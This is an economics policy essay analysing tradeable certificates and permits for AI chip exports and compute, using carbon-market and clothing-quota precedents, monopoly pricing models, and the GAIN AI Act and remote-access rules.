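In an open market, certificates go to the highest bidders, however dangerous those bidders are. Suppose there are certificates for two chips, and each chip costs 30. A military laboratory would pay 200 for a chip, and three civilian companies would pay 90, 70 and 60. The laboratory gets one chip, and the company that would pay 90 gets the other.

If the government bars the laboratory, the chips go to the companies that would pay 90 and 70. The second company could then resell its chip to the laboratory for up to 200, as much as 130 more than the chip is worth to it. Any quota creates this temptation, but open trading would make it easy for a front company to get certificates without explaining what it wants the chips for.

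An exporter should therefore need approval for the buyer as well as a certificate. The registry could also open accounts only for companies that officials had checked. Smugglers already get past such checks, and trading certificates would not stop them.

### Permits for large training runs

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes tradeable permits meant to make AI developers spend more on safety. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. It would cap the total compute for those runs and require developers to hold permits, measured in units of compute, which they could trade. Random audits with escalating penalties would enforce the cap.

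The number of permits a developer needs would also depend on risk:

permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

Independent evaluators would help set the multiplier. A developer with strong safeguards might have a multiplier of 0.5, and one with weak safeguards a multiplier of 2. For a training run of 20 units, the first would need 10 permits and the second 40. If permits cost $1 million each, the second developer could save $20 million by improving its safeguards enough to lower its multiplier to 1.

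That is a strong incentive, but it means the cap no longer fixes the amount of compute. With 100 permits, developers could use 50 units if all their multipliers were 2, or 200 units if they were all 0.5. This makes sense if developers with a multiplier of 0.5 are a quarter as risky per unit as those with a multiplier of 2. If they have only learned to pass the evaluations, the scheme allows more dangerous training. Christoph compares the multipliers to bank capital rules, under which riskier loans require more capital. Banks can test those risk weights against decades of loan losses, but nobody has comparable data on harm from frontier AI.

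Christoph also acknowledges that compute is not itself a harm, that developers could split a training run into pieces below the threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring to spy on companies. However, much of the data needed already exists, because cloud companies record GPU use by the hour for billing. Auction revenue could also pay for auditors in countries that have none.

The proposal would not limit chip supply directly. A company could still buy a million chips and use them to run existing models. The scheme would also do little to restrain a rival country that stayed out. It might reduce participants' demand for chips, since some companies buy them mainly for large training runs.

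### Allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, which aims to save energy and help smaller companies, covers only inference (running a finished model for users). They exempt training because they fear that a cap on all computation would damage research. A data centre can use the same chips for training and inference, so a regulator would have to check what each company reported as training.

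Each year, company i would receive free allowances for electrical power:

A = O × B × C

O is the number of calculations the company performs, B is a benchmark for the power needed per calculation, and C is an "assistance factor" that the regulator normally sets at 1. The regulator could lower C for a company that runs on fossil fuels, broke the rules the year before or abused a monopoly. If the company's power use per calculation is E, its allowances cover F = A/E calculations. An efficient company gets more allowances than it needs and can sell or save the extra ones.

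The paper includes a proof that companies would do fewer calculations under such a scheme. It assumes that a company doing x calculations has a loss of 1/xᵏ, where a lower loss means a better model and k measures how quickly more computing helps. Each calculation costs a. Without a scheme, the company picks x to maximise:

−1/xᵏ − ax

The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Now let the company trade its allowances at a price of b per calculation. Every calculation it does uses up an allowance that it could have sold or would have had to buy, so the real cost rises from a to a + b:

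x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

If k = 1 and both a and b are 0.01, the company cuts its calculations from 10 to about 7.1.

The algebra is right, but it proves less than it seems to. The company's allocation F does not appear in the answer, and a tax of b would have the same effect. The proof also takes the price as given. Suppose every company is like this one and has allowances for 10 calculations. At a price of 0.01, each company wants to sell 2.9 and nobody wants to buy, so the price falls to zero and they all go back to doing 10. The scheme reduces computing only if the regulator issues fewer allowances than companies would otherwise use.

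The allocation formula makes that hard to guarantee. A company that does more calculations gets more allowances, so if all companies doubled their output, the total would double too. The model leaves out this link. If an allowance for one unit of power costs p, each extra calculation uses allowances worth pE but earns the company new ones worth pBC. The net cost is:

p(E − BC)

For a company at the benchmark, with C equal to 1, this is zero. A more efficient company would profit from doing more calculations. A delay between output and allocation would weaken this effect but not remove it.

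The formula rewards companies for using less power per calculation, which is part of what Bornstein and Bedi want, but total energy use could still grow. The regulator could prevent this by setting the total first and scaling every company's allocation down to fit. Even then, the scheme would be a poor substitute for export controls, because it would limit the power a company used to run models for its customers but not how many chips it could buy.

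### Permits to build compute

Plan A, the policy recommendation at the centre of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is much more ambitious. In that scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. One of the plan's measures caps how many robots and how much compute each country can build. Governments auction permits to build them, and companies can trade the permits.

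In the scenario, production can grow no more than fourfold a year. That is a loose cap today, since the compute sold each quarter has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, but the scenario assumes that AI-run factories could otherwise expand much faster. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 250 times the world's total AI compute in May 2026. At the recent pace of one doubling every seven months, the world would reach that much compute in early 2031.

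In the scenario, demand is so high by 2032 that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. If companies bought permits for all 80 million robots at that price, the government would receive $16 trillion, or roughly $47,000 for each American. This is close to the $45,000 "Citizen's Dividend" that the government pays in the scenario that year. A permit market can become a large part of public finance if the cap is tight enough.

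*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) analyses these permits as a form of tax on capital. In the paper's model, once AI can do all essential work, machines such as chips and robots become the bottleneck, and nearly all income goes to their owners. Taxing that income reduces inequality if the government pays the money out equally, but increases inequality if the government spends it on AI subsidies. By this reasoning, who gets the permit revenue matters at least as much as how companies trade the permits.

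Under the enforcement scheme that Astral Codex Ten describes, chip factories, buyers and data centres would all have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. The chips would eventually contain software that lets either government stop them. The post compares this with American rules for addictive medicines and guesses that it would raise chip prices by a few percent. That seems reasonable for the paperwork, but it cannot include the permits, which could cost far more than the hardware once the cap is tight.

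Plan A could also extend to consumer devices. A developer would need an estimated 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, so there is little risk today. If production were on course to roughly double, governments could introduce tradeable permits for ordinary chips or require designs that cannot train AI.

This is the only one of the three schemes that limits chip supply, and the limit covers both countries together. China is a partner in the agreement, gets its own permits, and can check that no extra permits are in use. The United States could not use the same design against China if China refused to take part. It could use the inspections and the auction in an export scheme, but that scheme would not cover Chinese factories.

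### Lessons from carbon permits

The European Union started its carbon market in 2005 with too many permits. Governments had little reliable data on emissions and relied heavily on companies' own forecasts. The first measured emissions, published in 2006, were below the cap, and the price fell sharply. Companies could not save those permits for use after 2007, so by the end of that year they were almost worthless. Regulators later tightened the cap, and Christoph reports that the emissions it covers have since fallen by roughly 47%. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because of cheaper renewable energy and slower industrial growth.

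A regulator of chip exports would start with better data, because Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, but the regulator could still misjudge demand. If the United States had issued certificates for 850,000 H200s in January 2026, they would probably have been cheap for months, because Beijing was blocking most imports. The low price would not have meant that the cap was working or that Chinese companies had lost interest in American chips. Someone could also have stockpiled cheap certificates in case Beijing changed its mind, which is an argument for short expiry dates.

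The carbon market also attracted tax fraud. Value-added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that the seller collects and passes on to the government. A typical fraud had four steps:

1. A company in one EU country buys permits from another EU country without paying VAT.
2. It sells them at home and charges the buyer VAT of around 20%.
3. It disappears without passing the VAT on.
4. The buyer reclaims the VAT from the government and sells the permits abroad, where the cycle can start again.

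Criminals had earlier done this with mobile phones and computer chips, but permits suited the fraud better because they could cross a border in seconds. In 2009 Europol, the EU's police agency, put the loss at about €5 billion. Governments largely stopped the fraud by making the buyer account for the tax, so the seller had no VAT to steal. In early 2011 the European Commission also suspended transfers between registries after hackers stole permits from companies' accounts.

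Neither crime let companies emit more than the cap allowed, because the number of permits stayed the same. A weak registry could do more damage with chips. A fraudster who opened an account under a false name could acquire a right to export chips, and the harm would continue after the police caught him.

### Lessons from Hong Kong's clothing quotas

Hong Kong's clothing quota system is the closest precedent for tradeable export rights. For three decades until the end of 2004, the United States and other rich countries limited clothing imports from poorer ones, mainly to protect their own factories. They usually let the exporting government divide up each quota. Hong Kong gave most of its quota to companies that had exported before and let them transfer it, permanently or for a single year. A company that left too much unused could lose some of its future allocation.

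Quota moved through the market from companies that did not need it to those that did. Its prices were visible, and the economists Kala Krishna and Ling Hui Tan used them in several studies in the 1990s. In one, with Refik Erzan, they tested the common assumption that exporters who hold the quota keep all the scarcity rent. If they did, Hong Kong clothing would have cost as much as similar American clothing once the price of the quota, the tariff and transport were included. It generally cost less, which suggests that American importers kept some of the rent, although lower quality could explain part of the difference.

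A large chip buyer with few rivals may be able to bargain for a share of the rent, though governments tend to assume that they decide who gets it when they decide who gets the certificates. The rule about unused quota would also be worth copying because it discourages hoarding, but it may lead a company to export goods it would rather not sell just to protect next year's allocation.

The comparison with Hong Kong clothing does not hold after the sale, because American officials care who uses a chip, and the buyer can rent it to someone in another country. Exporters did evade clothing quotas, by sending goods through a country with spare quota and labelling them with a false origin. Chip smugglers similarly ship servers through Malaysia, but they lie about the destination.

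### Could compute futures supply the unit?

A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. Exchanges now want to offer futures on the price of renting AI chips. CME Group, a large American exchange company, planned to launch contracts on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips in October 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). Each contract would cover the cost of renting one type of chip for a month, which might seem to give regulators a ready-made unit of compute.

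CME missed that date because it did not have approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator (Campbell, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The CFTC's review of two rental futures was due to run until 9 November (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). On 18 November two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval for theirs (Srinivasan, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*, 2026). The prediction market Kalshi already had a similar product in August, and CME's chief executive complained about the difference in treatment (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, 2026).

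CME's contracts would follow indexes from Silicon Data, which collects rental prices from hyperscalers, smaller cloud companies and private deals and converts them into a standard hourly price. 杨 points out in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that compute, unlike oil or gold, cannot be stored, so an hour in which a chip sits idle is lost. If a regulator let companies save chip-hour certificates, they would therefore be saving permission to compute, which they could use all at once if they had enough chips.

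The contracts do not provide a common unit, because H100-hours and B200-hours have separate indexes. Neither has a single price, since exchanges are working with several competing index companies, according to *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026). Buyers also care about more than the type of chip. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) gives the example of a customer who might want B200s for an uninterrupted stretch but accept more hours on H100s at a lower price. It describes plans for combinatorial auctions, in which buyers bid on whole packages of chips and hours.

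A regulator has a simpler problem than these buyers because it only needs to decide how much each chip counts towards the cap. TPP is a rough measure of that, and rental prices could help correct it. By TPP, a B200 counts for about 2.3 H100s. If B200s consistently rented for three times as much as H100s, that would suggest they were more useful than TPP implies, and the regulator could require about 30% more certificates for each one. It should make such changes rarely and use prices averaged over a long period, because rental prices also depend on shortages and electricity costs.

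Futures cannot replace certificates, because traders can create as many contracts as they like and a contract that pays out in cash gives its holder no right to a chip. Futures would be useful to a government mainly as a source of prices. If the rental price of an H200 were much higher in Malaysia than in the United States, for example, officials would have an early sign that the cap was tight and smuggling was becoming more profitable.

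## Who gains market power when chip supply is capped?

In the invented example so far, whoever holds the right to export receives the scarcity rent from a cap. This is correct only if chip sellers compete. Nvidia has so little competition that it could raise its export prices until certificates were worth almost nothing, so a government that wanted the money would do better with a charge. A large cloud company or AI laboratory might also buy certificates to keep its rivals short of chips, although this is a greater danger with limits on owning or using chips than with limits on exports.

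### A seller with few rivals

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. At that margin, a $30,000 chip costs about $7,600 to supply, not counting research. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at about 90%, and its margin about 20 percentage points above that of its nearest rival. Nvidia's share of the world's AI compute is lower, probably because the total includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

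This example uses the earlier demand curve, P = 100 − Q, with P in thousands of dollars and Q in thousands of chips, and ignores smuggling. Exporting a chip costs a seller $30,000, the price it could have got at home. Under a quota of 20,000 chips, foreign buyers will pay $80,000 per chip. If many sellers compete, none can get more than $30,000 for the chip itself, so a certificate is worth the remaining $50,000.

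A single seller that can set a separate export price charges 80. A foreign buyer that needs a certificate to import the chip will then pay nothing for the certificate. If the seller has to hand in the certificate instead, the auction still raises nothing, because only the seller can use the certificates, so nobody bids against it.

With no quota, the single seller would maximise (100 − Q − 30)Q by selling 35 chips at a price of 65. A cap above 35 therefore wouldn't change its sales, although a cap of 50 would cut exports if sellers competed.

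| | Competing sellers | Single seller |
|---|---|---|
| Exports with no cap | 70 | 35 |
| Foreign price with no cap | 30 | 65 |
| Foreign price with a quota of 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Value of a certificate | 50 | 0 |
| Who gets the $1 billion rent | Government or certificate holders | The seller |

*The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (Krishna, 1990) shows that a government auctioning licences to import a monopolist's goods never raises any money if the monopolist can charge different prices in different countries.

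Resellers could stop Nvidia from charging foreign buyers more than home buyers, by buying chips at home and exporting them. But Krishna found that licences can be worthless even then, as long as the quota is not too far below what the monopolist would have sold anyway. Suppose home buyers have the same demand curve as foreign buyers, each chip costs 30 to make, and the seller has to charge everyone the same price. With no quota, it charges 65 and sells 35 chips in each market. Under an export quota of 30, it charges 70, the highest price at which foreigners still buy all 30, and certificates are worth nothing. Under a quota of 20, it would have to charge 80 to take the whole rent, but that would lose too many sales at home, so it charges 75 and a certificate is worth 5. The export cap therefore raises the home price from 65 to 75, though a government might have expected the price to fall.

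How much this matters for Nvidia depends on whether it can price exports separately. It probably can to some extent, because Chinese companies paid much more per unit of computing power for the H20 than other buyers paid for standard chips. If Nvidia had to charge one price, certificates would be worth more, because few sellers would raise prices for most of their customers to collect a rent from the rest, and 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

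Nvidia also seems to charge less than customers would pay, since they often wait months for its chips. It may be trying not to drive them to competitors. Huxiu reports that AMD's quarterly data-centre revenue has more than doubled to $6.7 billion, and that Google and Amazon have begun selling their own chips to other companies. But a few competitors might not be enough to give certificates much value. Krishna (1988), in a working paper also called *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, found that with two or a few foreign sellers, licences still raise no revenue unless the quota is quite restrictive.

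One remedy is to share the auction revenue with the seller, so that the seller loses money if it makes certificates worthless. Krishna shows in *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas* that this can restore the missing revenue. In the one-price example with a quota of 20, the government collects $100 million without sharing. If it promised the seller half the revenue, the seller would lower its price from 75 to 70 and a certificate would be worth 10. The government's half would still be $100 million, and home buyers would pay less. The remedy does not work if the seller can price exports separately, because it can then take the whole rent without losing any home sales.

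A charge is simpler. With separate pricing and a quota of 20, the government could charge up to 30 per chip, raising up to $600 million, and the seller would still export the full quota. A higher charge would reduce exports below the quota. An auction with a minimum price of 30 would have the same effect as a charge of 30.

### A dominant certificate holder

Hahn and Stavins point out in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* that Montgomery's result, that trading works equally well whoever gets the permits at the start, holds only under certain conditions. Hahn (1984) showed in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* that competition is one of these conditions, using a model of one dominant company and many small ones that cannot influence the price.

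If the dominant company starts with more permits than it would hold in a competitive market, it sells too few, to keep the price high. If it starts with fewer, it buys too few, to keep the price low. Its market power disappears only if it starts with exactly the competitive amount and so has no reason to trade.

Suppose a government issues 80 certificates for owning chips. A large cloud company that holds L certificates values the last one at 100 − L, and the small companies, which together hold S, value their last one at 100 − S. In a competitive market each side would hold 40, at a price of 60. Now suppose the large company starts with all 80 and sells x of them at a price of 100 − x. Each extra sale brings in 100 − 2x after allowing for the lower price on the others, and costs the company a certificate that it values at 20 + x:

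100 − 2x = 20 + x, so x = 26.7

| Large company starts with | Large company ends with | Small companies end with | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 80 | 53.3 | 26.7 | 73.3 |

Most certificates would go to cloud companies if the government gave them out according to who owned chips, but AI laboratories would get many more if it went by who used them. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. Google alone holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and three-quarters of Google's compute comes from its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. But OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by another Epoch AI estimate.

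Giving companies certificates for the chips they already own would keep Hahn's problem small at first, because everyone would start near the amount they wanted, but this would not last. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes the laboratories as becoming hyperscalers themselves. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Even if that forecast is too bold, an allocation based on 2025 ownership would soon leave cloud companies with more certificates than they need and laboratories with too few.

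Letting companies save certificates would help a dominant seller. *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) simulates a market in which companies can store an initial stock of permits. If one large company starts with the whole stock, it sells slowly, and the initial price is 55% above the competitive level. If it starts with none of the stock, it can push the price down by only about 4%, because small holders expect the price to recover and refuse to sell cheaply. This is another reason to make certificates expire quickly.

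### Buying certificates to shut out rivals

The company in Hahn's model only wants to make money from permits. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) considers a company that also competes with the other permit holders for customers. As Montero explains their argument, such a company has a reason to sell fewer permits or buy more, because higher permit prices raise its rivals' costs and therefore the price of what they all sell.

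A large AI laboratory could afford to buy the $3.3 billion of certificates in the earlier export scheme and leave them unused. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so the certificates would cost it about a month's compute spending. If a laboratory with that budget could earn an extra $5 billion by delaying a smaller competitor's next model, the purchase would be profitable.

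But the laboratory would bear the whole cost, while its other large competitors would also gain from the delay. A cloud company has another reason to hold back, because it may earn money from the company it would shut out. Google rents compute to Anthropic and competes with it through Google DeepMind. It would probably rather raise the price it charges Anthropic than refuse to supply it.

Pollution markets provide a little evidence. In the American sulphur market, four companies received 43% of the permits for 1995 to 1999, but Montero reviews two studies that found no sign of market power there. But Kolstad and Wolak argue that electricity companies in the southern California market for nitrogen oxides used permits to increase their power over electricity prices. Nearly a quarter of those permits had gone to plants that sold into the California electricity market.

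Montero also doubts that regulators could detect exclusion by watching who buys permits. In his numerical example, a dominant company trades exactly as many permits when it has market power over its product as when it doesn't. With that power, it has a reason to sell fewer permits, to raise its rivals' costs, but it also cuts its own output and so has more permits to spare. A chip regulator would learn more by checking for idle certificates and idle chips.

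### What the exporting country gains

If American chip sellers competed fiercely, they would push the export price down to 30 and foreign buyers would get most of the benefit from trade. The government could do better for the country by making the sellers act together. The standard way to calculate how far to go is the optimal export tax:

t = 1 / ε

Here t is the tax as a share of the price foreigners pay, and ε is their elasticity of demand, the percentage by which their purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The tax should be high when buyers have few alternatives.

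In the example, the country's gain is (100 − Q − 30)Q, the same expression a single seller maximises, so the best quantity is again 35 and the best price 65. Elasticity at that point is 65/35, or 1.86, so the optimal tax is 54% of the foreign price, or 35 per chip, and raises $1.2 billion.

A single seller already sets a price of 65 without any charge, so adding one mainly moves money from the company to the government. With the 7.5 charge from the earlier example, the seller exports 31.25 chips and raises its price by 3.75 to 68.75, absorbing the other half of the charge. The government collects $234 million, but the country as a whole loses $14 million because exports fall below the most profitable level.

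The cost of a security limit therefore depends on the structure of the industry. If sellers compete, cutting exports from 70 to 20 earns the country an extra $1 billion. With a single seller, the same quota reduces the country's earnings from $1.225 billion to $1 billion. The United States is probably closer to the single-seller case, though not all of this money belongs to Americans, because foreigners own some of Nvidia's shares and Taiwanese and Korean suppliers take part of the profit.

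Demand is also becoming more elastic in China, where domestic chips now have more than half the market, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). If elasticity were 4 and sellers competed, the optimal tax would be 25% of the foreign price. Companies that train the most advanced models still prefer Nvidia's chips, so their demand may be much less elastic than that of companies that only run finished models.

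The formula assumes that other countries do not retaliate. In the example with competing sellers, the optimal tax costs foreign buyers $1.8 billion, 1.5 times the exporter's gain, so their governments have good reason to respond. China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. In November 2025 it suspended some of these restrictions as part of a deal in which the United States suspended its affiliates rule. China can also refuse to let its companies import chips, as it has with most of the H200s. The economist Harry Johnson showed in the 1950s that a country can still be better off after a tariff war, but both sides may lose.

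Allies such as Taiwan could also put their own charge on chips bound for foreign buyers. If Taiwan set the charge that earned it the most, and the United States then added the charge that suited it best, exports would fall to 17.5. The two countries would together earn $919 million, less than the $1.2 billion that a single optimal tax would raise.

Outsiders can also find it hard to tell why a government is limiting exports. Montero points out that a country could raise the world price of carbon permits by taxing permit exports, and that critics would find it hard to object if the tax revenue paid for research on clean technology. A limit on chip exports imposed for security reasons could also raise world prices, whatever the government intended.

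### Would rules against hoarding work?

**Holding limits** cap the share of certificates one company can hold. If Google holds a quarter of all compute, a 10% limit on certificates for owning chips would force it to give up more than half of its compute. A limit on spare certificates, those not matched to a chip, would prevent hoarding with much less disruption. For exports, a strict limit makes little sense while Nvidia dominates. If no exporter could hold more than a quarter of the certificates, most of the cap would go unused unless AMD, Google and others could supply the rest.

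Under **use-or-lose rules**, a company loses certificates that it leaves idle. To keep an ownership certificate from a rival, it would have to buy a chip as well, which raises the cost in the earlier example from 33.3 to 63.3. A rich company might still do this, and could run unimportant jobs on the chips to make them look busy. With an export cap, the government may not want to reissue unused certificates, because hoarding them keeps chips from dangerous users, though it also harms foreign buyers and competing exporters.

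**Reserved shares** give small companies some certificates before anyone else can buy them. The small companies' total rises by less than the number reserved, because the large company then sells them fewer. In the ownership example, suppose the small companies get 10 certificates and the large company gets the other 70. The large company then sells 20 instead of 26.7, so the small companies end up with 30, which is 3.3 more than before. To reach the competitive outcome, the government would have to reserve 40 for them. If small companies can resell their reserved certificates, some will sell them for cash instead of using them.

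**Auction design** matters because the most obvious format, in which every winner pays the same price, encourages large bidders to ask for less than they want. A large company could even stay out of the auction and buy from the winners afterwards. In the ownership example, it would then get 26.7 certificates at 46.7 each instead of 40 at 60, and be better off despite having fewer.

Montero's solution is to give each bidder a rebate, so that it pays only what its certificates would have been worth to the other bidders. In the example, the large company gets 40 certificates. The small companies would have valued these at between $20 million and $60 million each, or $1.6 billion in total, so the large company pays $1.6 billion instead of $2.4 billion. It has no reason to understate its demand, because its bid affects how many certificates it gets but not what it pays for any given number.

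The design would be politically awkward because the large company pays an average of 40 per certificate, while each small one pays close to 60. In Montero's application to polluters on a Chilean river, the rebates ranged from $38 for the smallest source to nearly $578,000 for a paper mill. The design also does not stop a company from buying certificates to keep them from rivals, because a company that gains when its rivals run short can honestly bid more for that reason.

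Prices in real auctions may not reliably measure scarcity either. *Tariffying auctions* (McAfee, Takacs and Vincent, 1999) compared the prices of import licences auctioned in New Zealand in the 1980s with later resale prices. Either the auction prices were too low or the resale prices were too high to fit the paper's model.

For an ownership scheme, the best combination is probably a limit on spare certificates, short expiry dates and an auction. For exports, a minimum price would do more good than any of these rules as long as one company makes most of the chips.

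### How do export controls compare?

Under export controls nobody can buy up a rival's licences, but officials have to decide who gets them. ITIF's *Export Controls on AI Chips*, written against the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, gives the example of a country capped at 25,000 GPUs, to which three American companies each want to ship 10,000. A market would give the certificates to the highest bidders, whereas officials would need some other rule and the companies would have good reason to lobby them. ITIF also expected foreign governments to campaign for higher caps.

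Compliance costs also favour large companies. To get faster access under the draft rule, cloud companies had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding American standard for protecting government data. A hyperscaler that already sells to the government can spread that cost over a huge business, while a new cloud company may not be able to afford it. Weak administration could make this worse. American Affairs' *The Scramble for AI Computing Power* reported in 2024 that BIS managed export licences from a giant spreadsheet, so companies with experienced lawyers were probably better able to get their licences approved.

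If the government gave certificates away, companies would still lobby, but over the formula for allocating them. An auction would leave less to lobby for, though companies would still argue about the size of the cap and the list of approved buyers. Neither licences nor certificates reduce Nvidia's market power. In the example, Nvidia can charge 80 per chip whether officials use licences or certificates to cap sales at 20 chips.

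## What happens if domestic firms hold the chips or the certificates?

A government can limit who holds AI chips as well as how many leave the country. American firms could get first claim on new chips, keep the chips and rent them to foreigners, or hold all the certificates that exporters need. Renting gives the United States the most control, because an American owner can cut off a customer, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained. Giving American firms first claim limits exports only while chips are scarce. Giving them the certificates would probably not reduce exports below the cap, unless one firm held most of the certificates and had the most to lose from foreign competition.

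### First claim on chips

The best-known proposal for putting domestic buyers first is the GAIN AI Act, short for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. An early draft, from September 2025, gave Americans priority over all foreign buyers, including allies, according to Tom's Hardware. The Senate bill of November 2025, U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), covers only buyers headquartered in China and other "countries of concern". It would work like this:

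1. A seller that wants to export chips to such a buyer publishes a notice offering them to Americans.
2. Americans have at least 15 business days to ask for the chips.
3. An American who asks gets preference over the foreign buyer, but must take "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days.
4. If any chips are left, the seller applies for an export licence. It certifies that it has no backlog of American orders, does not foresee one in the 12 months after the export, and is not offering foreigners better prices or terms.
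5. BIS refuses any application without this certification.

The first three steps could take six weeks. The backlog test in the fourth step is stricter, because it also covers comparable chips made in a similar way. An overdue order for Nvidia's Blackwell chips could therefore block exports of H200s. Read literally, the bill counts even one small overdue order as a backlog, so an American AI company could block a rival's purchase by ordering chips that Nvidia cannot deliver on time.

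The bill does not specify the price American buyers have to pay. If a Chinese company offers $80,000 for a chip that normally sells for $30,000, the seller might be able to ask Americans to match the offer, and few would. If the seller has to accept the normal price, Americans could buy many more chips.

Either way, exports to China would be whatever Americans leave, regardless of how dangerous those exports are. If a seller can make 100 chips and Americans order 90, 10 are left for China. If American orders rise to 95, exports fall to 5, and if orders drop to 60, exports rise to 40.

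### The arguments over GAIN

Supporters of the bill point to chip shortages. One of them, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told investors "everything's sold out". This is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show that sales to China caused much of it.

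*Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that foreigners will offer less for chips if an American can take over the deal at the last minute. This is a bigger problem when someone is buying a company, because preparing a bid costs much more than placing an order for standard chips that falls through. The paper also predicts that the public notices will help foreign chipmakers compete, but the Senate bill lets sellers keep customers' names, prices, contract terms and delivery dates secret.

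Its complaint about the backlog test is more convincing. A seller would have to forecast a year of demand and the output of factories it does not own, and officials could judge that forecast with hindsight.

Brookings adds that electricity limits American AI more than chips do, and quotes Amazon and Microsoft executives who said something similar in October 2025. But if American companies cannot power more chips, they will order fewer and GAIN will block fewer exports, so the argument makes the bill look less useful but also less harmful. Amazon and Microsoft both donate to Brookings, though Microsoft supported the bill.

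*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, makes a similar pair of claims. It calls the shortage "nonexistent", quoting a White House official from July 2025, and warns that American chipmakers would lose foreign revenue. But without a shortage, few Americans would claim chips bound for China, so sellers would mostly lose time rather than revenue. CSIS's charge of protectionism is stronger, because a chip in a Chinese military laboratory is equally dangerous whether or not an American wanted to buy it.

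The January 2026 rule provides some evidence about a weaker version of the first claim. It already requires exporters of H200s to promise that sales to China will not leave American customers short, but about 600,000 H200s reportedly reached Hong Kong anyway, in a year when TSMC could not meet demand. American customers may have preferred newer chips, or the promises may be too easy to make. GAIN would be harder to evade because an American customer with an overdue order could show the order to BIS.

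### Is first claim now law?

The Senate passed GAIN in October 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). The House version did not include it, and negotiators left it out of the final text that December, according to a news report reposted by Spiegelstuff (2025). The separate Senate bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 3150 (119th) Bill Overview*.

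Senator Jim Banks, GAIN's main sponsor, has since moved on to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. Before licensing less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports will not undermine American supply, according to his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), whereas under GAIN the seller would make that promise.

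*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add OVERWATCH to the new defence bill. Congress still has to pass the bill, and GAIN is not law.

### Renting instead of selling

An American buyer with first claim could buy chips bound for a Chinese company, install them in Virginia, and rent them to that company. Whether this defeats the purpose depends on how much control the American owner has over the chips.

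Suppose the United States allows foreigners 20,000 more chips a year for five years, and then relations break down. If foreigners bought the chips, they still have 100,000 that work. If they rented them from American companies, they lose access to all 100,000 as soon as the companies close their accounts.

American rules on renting computing power were loose until recently. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that the government might have left this gap open on purpose. Renting lets the government see what Chinese technology companies are doing, keeps those companies as customers of American cloud providers, and gives Washington access it can threaten to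 cut off. These advantages are plausible, but Carnegie inferred the motive from the government's failure to act.

Chinese companies will rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100s abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to South China Morning Post figures cited in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Авдеев, 2026). The 2026 figure is about half of all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. The 2027 forecast came out before BIS restricted remote access in November.

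### The exemption for American companies

The November rule favours American owners. Its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries does not apply if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. If a Malaysian company and Microsoft built identical data centres in Malaysia, only the Malaysian company's supplier would need a licence.

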